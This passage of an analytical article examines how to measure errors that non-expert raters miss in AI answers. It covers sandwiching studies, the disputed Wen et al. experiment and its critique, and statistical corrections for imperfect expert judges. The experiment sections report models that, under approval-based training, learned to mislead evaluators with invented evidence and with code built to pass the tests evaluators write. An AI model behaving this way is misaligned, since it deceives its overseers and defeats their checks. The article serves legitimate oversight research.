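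After half an hour of searching, the non-experts scored 9 points above guessing and 31 points below the experts. The comparison doesn't show how many of those 9 points came from the search, because the summary gives no score for the same people without it.

The size of the remaining gap also depends on the questions, which the authors deliberately wrote to be "Google-proof". The widely used Diamond subset contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. A large gap on that subset is partly a result of this selection, and searching may help non-experts more with ordinary medical or legal questions.

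The ten people who searched without AI in Recchia and colleagues' experiment scored 73% on questions with two options, which is much better relative to chance than 34% on questions with four. If people either know an answer or guess, the scores correspond to finding about 46% and 12% of the answers. Recchia and colleagues' questions were also hard to look up word for word, but a dictionary or legal guide could often settle part of the problem.

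GPQA tests whether people can find an answer. Checking a model's answer may be easier, because the answer supplies terms to search for. It could also be harder if the answer sends the search in the wrong direction, as may have happened to the freelancers.

Strong models can also outscore the experts. Results from December 2025 on the UK government's *GPQA* test page show Gemini 3 Pro scoring 92.9% on the Diamond questions, compared with an expert baseline of 69.7%. A sandwiching experiment needs experts who can reliably judge the model's work, so on questions like these an answer key would have to replace them. Researchers can still use the questions to test whether non-experts catch a strong model's remaining errors, but at 92.9% there are only about 14 in the whole Diamond set.

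### Non-experts specifying software

Many tasks people give models have no answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to people who want a website but can't program. They may be unable to describe everything the site needs or to check the finished code. The paper's method divides the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, or replies that they don't care or don't know, and the system adjusts the remaining questions. A model then writes a requirements document, the detailed description that a programmer would work from.

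To score the document, the researchers compared it with a target document based on a real website and counted the share of the target's requirements that it met:

| Model writing the document | No questions asked | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

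The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's increase from 0.359 to 0.554 over ordinary conversation. This baseline makes the improvement look larger, because ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the improvement is 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude.

The paper says that its method lets non-experts produce expert-level documents, but the main experiment had no human users. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated them, using the target document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. Another model judged the results. One hired person completed ten cases, and the scores also rose as that person answered more questions. No expert wrote documents under the same conditions, so the paper has no expert-level score for comparison.

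Zhou, Xi and colleagues found that their simulated user gave the same answer as human annotators 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement between annotators. Three models agreed with each other on 87% to 90% of the judging decisions, but models can make the same mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with human experts.

The simulation also leaves out the customer's limited knowledge, which is the most important problem for missed errors. DeepSeek-R1 could consult the target document whenever it chose an option, while a real customer may not realise that a website taking payments needs a refund policy until someone asks. A customer might also approve a reasonable-sounding option that a programmer would reject. To count those mistakes, programmers would have to review each choice the customer made and record the bad ones.

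## Training a model on human approval: a disputed experiment

The model stayed fixed in the sandwiching experiments, but when developers train a model on people's verdicts, it may also learn to make errors that those people don't catch. Wen and colleagues tested for this by measuring the miss rate before and after training a model on a stand-in for human approval, and found that it rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Late that year, another team reported faults in the training code that cast doubt on what had caused the rise.

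### Two tasks with an answer key

For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Bowman and colleagues also used. They kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. For the programming task, the researchers used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

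Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in training, including readers who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than the average user.

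Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

Automated rewards replaced human judgments during training. On the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier human verdicts on arguments about such passages (the "task-specific" reward), and another on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users (the "general" reward). On the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation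 between evaluators.

### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

| | Miss rate before → after | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | Change in approval (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to figures from the experiment reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training.

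These numbers are enough to work out how the missed-error share changed. A missed error adds to both approval and mistaken verdicts, while a false alarm adds to mistaken verdicts and takes the same amount away from approval. Adding the two totals therefore cancels the false alarms:

rise in missed-error share = (rise in approval + rise in mistaken verdicts − rise in correctness) / 2

For the general reward, this gives a rise of (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points in approved wrong answers. Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers. The rating gap, with the answer key in place of experts, rose by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points, which is a fairly good estimate of the rise in approved wrong answers.

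The gap tracks missed errors less well for the task-specific reward. If correctness stayed the same, the missed-error share rose by 10.8 points, but the gap rose by only 6.0 points, little more than half as much, because evaluators also rejected more right answers after training.

The rise in the miss rate is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample contained roughly 100 questions that both versions got wrong, so if one person judged each answer, the margin of error on each rise is about ±13 points. Most evaluators also made more mistakes after the model was trained: 71% and 76% on the two reading comparisons, and 90% on programming. The programming result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people.

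The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. The readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### Comparing only shared errors

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that training couldn't change it just by changing which questions the model failed. This restriction works especially well for the reading task, where each question has two options. Both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, so only their arguments differ. The rise of about 24 points is therefore close to a persuasion effect, although the earlier version also argued for its answer rather than just stating it, and the later version was often more persuasive because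 it invented evidence. Evaluators also caught the earlier version contradicting itself, for example when it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

In one case, a program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while one written after training passed 26.8%. Evaluators recognized that the first was wrong but accepted the second, which had passed every test they wrote. The programs written after training were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. This may have contributed to the 18-point rise, but much of the rise could come from the reward, which trained the model to pass the kind of test that evaluators write.

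The restriction also leaves out every question on which training introduced or removed an error. If a developer halved the number of errors, this miss rate would not reflect the improvement, so the missed-error share needs reporting as well.

### Short of time, not knowledge

The readers could have found the right answers with more time, since the people who produced the answer key needed no special training, only enough time to read the passage. The reading experiment therefore mainly measures how training a model on human approval affects people in a hurry. By contrast, a patient reading about a 3.5 cm gallstone could not discover the 3 cm rule by rereading.

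The problems were hard, so the programmers may have lacked some skill as well as time. But they were far from lay raters, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The experiment can't show whether training widens the gap between experts and lay people, because experts given three minutes might have been misled just as often.

### A reward model without the story

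Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may be due to bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions. GPT-4o classified the passage as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It seems accurate enough for this check, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the whole passage.

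The reward models had even less information. They saw the question, the options and the model's argument but none of the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. When a model usually can't find the right answer and the judge that rewards it can't check its answers, training can teach it little except how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%. Since guessing would score 50%, the lower starting figure may count unfinished responses as wrong.)

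These changes did more than remove bugs. The new instructions told the reward model to distrust any quotation not marked as matching the passage, a defence against invented evidence that many training pipelines lack. In a partial rerun, the team kept the newer model and instructions but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the original instructions.

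The criticism applies less strongly to the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

### The reply

The forum version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a response from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say they wanted to see whether flawed supervision would lead a model to mislead people, and that they never prompted it to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. They also say that withholding the passage simulated human judges who have no time to check a long article, and that cutting text to fit is common in popular training software, even if the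 richest laboratories can avoid it.

The reply is convincing about intent, because rewarding an argument that sounds right is different from instructing a model to lie, and real reward models do have flaws that nobody chose. It is less convincing about realism. The human evaluators in the experiment were also short of time, but they had the passage and could look up a quotation. A shortage of time is also an odd reason to withhold the passage from the task-specific reward model, which was trained to imitate people who, according to the paper, had judged without a time limit.

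The paper also describes its training as standard, so a reader would not guess that the model usually lacked the information it needed. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, so the omission looks like shorthand. *The Policy Cliff* accepts the paper's description and presents the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF.

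### What the rerun leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the measured miss rates still hold for the outputs that the evaluators saw. People accepted far more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever was wrong with the code that produced them. The experiment still shows that a model can become more misleading to people when its training rewards only an automatic stand-in for their judgment. Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, and how large the effect is, remains in doubt. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems optimised on users' reactions.

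Their rerun doesn't show that the miss rate would stay flat under better training, because accuracy and the miss rate can rise together. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers had become as convincing as in the original experiment:

| | Wrong answers | Miss rate | Missed-error share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 51% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| After corrected training | 28% | 70.2% | 19.7% |

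This is only an illustration, because it combines error rates from the rerun with miss rates from the original study. The share of answers with missed errors would still be lower after training than before, unless the miss rate exceeded 85%.

### Other ways to train, other ways to mislead

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key and had people judge 160 randomly chosen questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than training itself, caused most of the original rise. But part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counted "unsure" as a rejection. On the reading task, evaluators chose "unsure" because the explanations of the model trained on the answer key were often unconvincing.

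Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions from before training, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. This training didn't reward persuasion, so a fall in evaluators' accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to persuade. Confused readers might reject right solutions as well as accept wrong ones, and the overall accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues report combines both kinds of error.

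They also tried a remedy in which a much smaller model learned to spot wrong solutions, including ones that the main model had written to fool it. The main model was then rewarded for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the smaller model. People could judge the resulting solutions as well as they could before training, but the main model's accuracy improved less than it did when correctness was the only goal.

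Newer experiments support parts of the original argument but don't report human miss rates. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80% and increased misleading language, such as unverified claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that small models rewarded only for persuading another model went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six. That reward is much cruder than approval, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

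A stricter judge can reduce the number of wrong answers a model learns, but it can also teach the model to withhold right ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports an experiment with model judges. At the default threshold, the model learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the judge then also rejected many right answers, and the model learned to withhold 20 to 44 correct answers it could have given per 100 new questions.

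The most useful next experiment would be to show the outputs from the corrected rerun to human evaluators. They would judge answers from before training, after training on approval and after training on the answer key, with the passage available each time. Giving some of them three minutes and others an hour would show how much of any rise in the miss rate comes from haste. To learn about expertise, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on questions where lay people can't find the answer just by reading longer.

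## What happens to the estimate when experts are wrong

The paired count (the share of answers that lay raters accept and experts reject) equals the missed-error share only if experts are always right. Suppose instead that experts catch a share d of the wrong answers that lay raters accept, and that they accept a share k of the right answers that lay raters accept. The count becomes:

paired count = e·m·d + (1 − e)(1 − a)(1 − k)

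The first term is the missed-error share, e·m, multiplied by the fraction of those errors that experts catch. The second term comes entirely from right answers. It is the share of answers that are right, 1 − e, multiplied by the fraction of those that lay raters accept, 1 − a, and by the fraction of those accepted answers that experts mistakenly reject, 1 − k.

Take the lay raters from the earlier example, with a miss rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, and fairly good experts with d = 0.8 and k = 0.95. Here is the count for a poor model and a much better one, as shares of all answers:

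| | Error rate 20% | Error rate 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True missed-error share | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Missed errors that experts catch | 9.6% | 0.96% |
| Right answers that experts reject | 3.4% | 4.17% |
| Paired count | 13.0% | 5.1% |

For the poor model, the estimate is nearly right, but only because the experts' two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, happen to cancel out. For the better model, the estimate is more than four times too high, and about 81% of the apparent errors are correct answers that an expert objected to. Persuasive errors are 90% less common in the better model than in the poor one, but the estimate is only 61% lower. The estimate would be 4.25% even for a model that made no mistakes.

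A k of 0.95 isn't pessimistic. In Armbruster and colleagues' study, specialists flagged potential harm in 5.7% of their judgments, and they hardly agreed on which answers to flag. Requiring two experts to object would raise k but lower d.

### Errors that convince both groups

The method misses any wrong answer that convinces both the expert and the lay rater. The most persuasive errors are the most likely to convince both, so the method is weakest on the errors it was meant to find. Lowering d, the share of persuasive errors that experts catch, from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the count for the poor model from 13.0% to 9.4%, although the true share is still 12%. The count for the better model falls only from 5.1% to 4.8%, because most of it comes from experts' mistaken objections.

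Suppose a developer's training makes the poor model's wrong answers more convincing to everyone. The error rate stays at 20%, the miss rate rises from 60% to 80%, and d falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The true missed-error share rises from 12% to 16%, but the paired count falls from 13.0% to 11.4%, so the developer would think the training had helped.

An expert's overall record is a poor guide to d, since the errors that lay raters accept tend to be subtler. An expert who catches 95% of the errors that lay raters reject and 80% of those they accept catches 86% overall. The values of d used here may also be too high for experts in a hurry. The first-round annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study, who included medical professionals, found only about a fifth of the errors.

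Replacing the experts with a panel of models doesn't remove shared blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous enough that the human majority's choice may be debatable, but the models' mistakes were still far from independent.

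Reviewing only the disputed answers again doesn't help either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, a paper on the reliability of model judges, points out that one common measure of disagreement is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

### Correcting for known mistakes

A team that knows d and k can calculate the true share from the count. Lee and colleagues apply this correction to automatic judges. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, which deals with medical tests. Here, the expert corresponds to the test, and the answers that lay raters accept correspond to the people tested.

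With C for the paired count and L for the share of answers that lay raters accept, the Rogan–Gladen correction is:

missed-error share = (C − L(1 − k)) / (d + k − 1)

If every accepted answer were right, the expected share of objections would be L(1 − k). Subtracting this leaves the excess due to real errors. The denominator, d − (1 − k), is the increase in the chance that an expert objects when an answer is wrong rather than right. For the better model, L is 84.5%, so the correction gives (5.125 − 4.225) / 0.75, or 1.2%, which is the true figure.

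When errors are rare, the correction requires very accurate values. If the team thinks k is 0.96 when it is really 0.95, the estimate nearly doubles to 2.3%. If the team thinks k is 0.94, the estimate drops to 0.1%, and at 0.93 it is negative.

This happens with real tests too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A second false positive among those 32 women would have made the estimate negative.

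The correction also assumes that error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies heavily on this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, then used the model's performance on 164 pairs to correct its verdicts on 65,704. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse one calibration for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for each. This is a bad assumption if one model is more persuasive than the others.

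No correction can recover errors when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tests automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected estimate was zero or less.

### Estimating mistakes from agreement

Measuring d and k directly requires some answers whose correctness is known. Latent-class models are designed to work without such answers. They treat whether each answer is right as an unknown, the "latent class", and infer it from the pattern of verdicts.

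Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for mistakes in patient records. Applied to experts rating answers, it works roughly like this:

1. Guess which answers are wrong, for instance by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each expert misses errors and how often each rejects right answers.
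3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong, giving more weight to the experts who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

If experts can be wrong, estimating the AI's error rate from yes-or-no verdicts takes at least three raters. With three raters there are seven unknowns, which are the AI's error rate and, for each rater, the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

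Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. They used data on two tuberculosis skin tests from an American school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed.

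A researcher could apply Hui and Walter's method to one expert and one lay rater, using easy and hard questions as the two populations. But the method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, and raters may well miss more of the errors in answers to hard questions. It also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But an expert and a lay rater read the same text, so a fabricated citation can fool both.

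### Why correlated mistakes break the model

Dawid and Skene's method usually relies on the same independence assumption. Suppose three experts each judge 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Each expert catches half the errors and never rejects a right answer. If their mistakes are independent, the halves they catch overlap only by chance. If they share blind spots completely, all three catch the same 100 errors and miss the other 100.

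| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three experts reject | 25 answers | 100 answers |
| Two reject | 75 answers | 0 |
| One rejects | 75 answers | 0 |
| None rejects | 825 answers | 900 answers |
| Model's estimate of the error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Model's estimate of the errors each expert catches | 50% | 100% |

In the middle column, the experts disagree often enough to show that each of them misses a lot, and the model correctly estimates that another 25 errors got past all three. In the last column, the experts agree about everything, and because the model treats agreement as accuracy, it estimates that they make no mistakes. Adding more experts who miss the same errors would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

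Pepe and Janes derive this problem algebraically in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005) and show it in data from three hearing tests on 666 subjects. The latent-class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, compared with 42% according to a gold-standard test. It also overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. The estimated rate can therefore be too high or too low. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they write that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

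With only three raters, researchers can't test the assumption, because fitting the model uses all seven numbers in the data. With four or more, they can let the raters' mistakes depend on each other. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend this even when it's unclear whether any dependence exists, because it reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they simulated five tests, one of which made its mistakes independently of the other four. For AI answers, a search of source documents might be similarly independent, but a fifth expert working from memory probably wouldn't be. Pepe and Janes also cite work showing that researchers usually can't tell from the data which form the dependence takes.

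Recent work on model judges has found the same limits. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on panels of model judges. The panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and the two methods recovered at most 11% of that shortfall, even with access to the correct labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments by one model. This corrects some overconfidence, but the paper also finds that recovering the truth depends on how differently the model treats true and false cases. If the model approves persuasive wrong answers as often as right ones, asking it again does not help tell them apart.

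### Bounds in place of a single figure

A team that doesn't trust the independence assumption can report a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if raters' mistakes can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%, because the same verdicts could always have come from raters who treat right and wrong answers identically. The range stays this wide if the team assumes only that raters reject wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

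Minimum values for d and k do narrow it. Applied to the paired count, Chen and colleagues' limits are:

(C − L(1 − k)) / k ≤ missed-error share ≤ C / d

If the lower limit is negative, it becomes zero. Suppose the team is confident that d is at least 0.7 and k at least 0.93. The missed-error share is then between 8.0% and 18.6% for the poor model and between 0% and 7.3% for the better one. The second range is too wide to show whether the model has a problem, but a point estimate of 5.1% would hide that uncertainty.

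These limits hold for any pattern of shared mistakes, as long as the minimum values are right. Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 1,000 chatbot responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of them toxic. With cautious minimums for each model's accuracy, the limits were 47% and 74%. Recording only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, would have widened the limits to 31% and 79%. A study with several experts should therefore record each expert's verdicts separately.

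### Planting errors

One way to get the minimum values is to plant errors. A team takes answers that it has carefully verified, inserts a known mistake into some of them, and mixes them all in with the ordinary answers. Experts and lay raters judge the whole set without knowing which answers are which. Among the planted errors that lay raters accept, the share that experts catch is an estimate of d. Among the verified right answers that lay raters accept, the share that experts also accept is an estimate of k.

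Estimating d, the share of errors that experts catch, from planted errors assumes that these are as hard to catch as the model's own. Suppose experts catch 90% of the planted errors but only 50% of the model's own. For the poor model, the uncorrected count is 9.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with d = 0.9 makes the estimate worse by lowering it to 6.4%, about half the true 12%.

The type of mistake matters a lot, since readers in Park and colleagues' experiment caught planted contradictions far more often than skipped steps. An error that omits something, like the gallstone advice, could be even harder to catch. A better source of errors than planting them is the model's own wrong answers to questions with an answer key, which have whatever persuasive features its training produced. These answers will be less useful if the model behaves differently on exam questions than on questions from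 the public.

Epping and colleagues' experiments with cell images suggest that planting too many errors may also make raters more alert. Someone has to check that each planted error is really there. Cecil and Freedman found 35 sections where their procedure should have inserted a mistake but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged one. They sent these sections for review because the annotators and GPT-5 could both have missed the mistake, or the model told to insert it could have failed to do so.

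### Checking a random sample

The most dependable but most expensive remedy is to draw a random sample of all the answers and have people who don't know the earlier verdicts check them slowly, with sources. If the slow check is right, the share of missed errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall share. This needs no assumption about d, k or independence.

The sample has to include answers that both groups accepted. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. Checking only flagged answers can remove mistaken objections, but it can't find errors that both groups missed.

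Removing experts' mistaken objections takes far less work than finding the errors they missed. Out of 10,000 answers from the better model, lay raters accept 8,450, and experts object to about 513 of those. Rechecking all 513 would remove the mistaken objections and leave 96 real errors, lowering the estimate from 5.1% to just under 1%. The 24 errors that experts missed are scattered among more than 7,900 answers that everyone accepted, so a careful check of 500 of these would find one or two on average. For a good model, it therefore makes sense to recheck every objection first, then use any remaining budget to check answers that nobody questioned.

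The quick verdicts can still make the careful sample more precise. The method in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adjusts the careful estimate by the difference between the quick count in the full set and in the sample:

estimate = careful share in sample + λ × (quick count in full set − quick count in sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the quick count predicts the careful result. Suppose the careful check finds missed errors in 1.4% of the sample. The quick count is 5.6% in the sample but 5.1% in the full set, so the sample happens to contain slightly too many disputed answers. With λ = 0.2, the estimate falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points, to 1.3%.

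The quick verdicts help much less as models improve. With the values of d and k used here and a very large set of quick ratings, they reduce the number of careful checks needed for a given precision by about 54% for the poor model, but by only 14% for the better one. Kohli cites a proof that if the quick judge is a model no more capable than the one it is judging, no correction can save more than half of the careful checks.

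Even a slow, careful check depends on the checker's judgment. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the medical experts and the fact-checkers disagreed on 27% of the disputed sections. Two medical experts ruling on the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The choice of standard also changed the results. By the medical experts' rulings, 87% of the first-round annotators' flags were right, compared with 75% by the fact-checkers' rulings. Where careful checkers disagree this much, a study should report the missed-error share under each standard.

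## Rating scales, sampling and sample size

The formulas so far need a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, but many studies collect stars or points, and a gap in average stars isn't an error rate. Suppose patients' ratings average 0.3 stars more than physicians'. On 30% of the answers, patients may have given five stars where physicians gave four, in which case they probably missed nothing important. But the average gap would be the same if patients gave five stars where physicians gave two on 10% of the answers, and they may have missed an error in every one of those.

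Raters also use scales differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe severe raters, who score everything lower than their colleagues do, and raters who avoid both ends of the scale. They reanalysed scores from OpenAI's summarisation study, in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Most raters seldom used the low scores and tended to give 7s, especially for factual accuracy. The summaries may have been good enough to earn those scores, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. Giving many 7s also hides differences in quality, because a rater who gives 7 to a decent summary can't score an excellent one higher.

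### How many stars count as acceptance

To turn stars into verdicts, researchers have to choose a cut-off. In this made-up example, experts gave three stars or fewer to 200 of 1,000 answers. Lay raters scored those 200 as follows:

| | Lay: 1–2 stars | Lay: 3 stars | Lay: 4 stars | Lay: 5 stars | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert: 1–2 stars | 15 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Expert: 3 stars | 10 | 25 | 45 | 40 | 120 |

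The estimated missed-error share depends on where acceptance begins for each group:

| Lay rater accepts at | Expert rejects at 1–2 stars | Expert rejects at 1–3 stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 stars | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 stars or more | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 3 stars or more | 6.5% | 17.5% |

Depending on the cut-offs, the same ratings support any figure from 2% to 17.5%, so a team that chooses them after seeing the results can largely choose its conclusion. The "maybe" votes in Shekar and colleagues' study of medical advice caused a similar problem. Asking "Is this answer correct?" avoids it because the researchers can't change the cut-off afterwards, though people will still differ in how sure they need to be before saying yes.

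A finer scale isn't necessarily more informative. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments using a survey about hate speech. On a working scale, it should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to move them up to "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, these steps were in no consistent order, even though the models agreed fairly well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758). The usual remedy is to merge categories. The survey's makers had already cut the genocide question from five answers to two because human raters had the same trouble with it.

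### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjust for severity with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The rating model accounts for the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the criterion (accuracy may be harder to score well on than clarity), the severity of the rater, and the threshold, which is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. If an average rater choosing between four and five stars is equally likely to give either, a rater with a severity of 1 gives five only 27% of the time, and a rater with a severity of −1 does so 73% of the time. Adjusting for these differences between raters changed the ranking of the AI models that had written the summaries.

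The model assigns each rater a single severity for all answers, which is risky when the aim is to find missed errors. If lay raters are generous only to wrong answers, because they can't see the errors, the model will treat part of that generosity as a general habit and remove it.

Anchoring vignettes, short examples that everyone rates, are another way to separate how people use a scale from what they perceive. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party, reported having less say than the Chinese. Respondents also rated how much say five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water had, from Alison, whose candidate was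 about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. Rescoring everyone relative to the examples put the Mexicans above the Chinese.

The simplest rescoring replaces each person's rating with its position among that person's own ratings of the examples. The new score is 1 if the rating is below the lowest example, 2 if it equals that example, 3 if it falls between the lowest two, and so on.

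The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the examples as for the thing being measured, and that everyone perceives the examples alike. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held in comparisons between countries.

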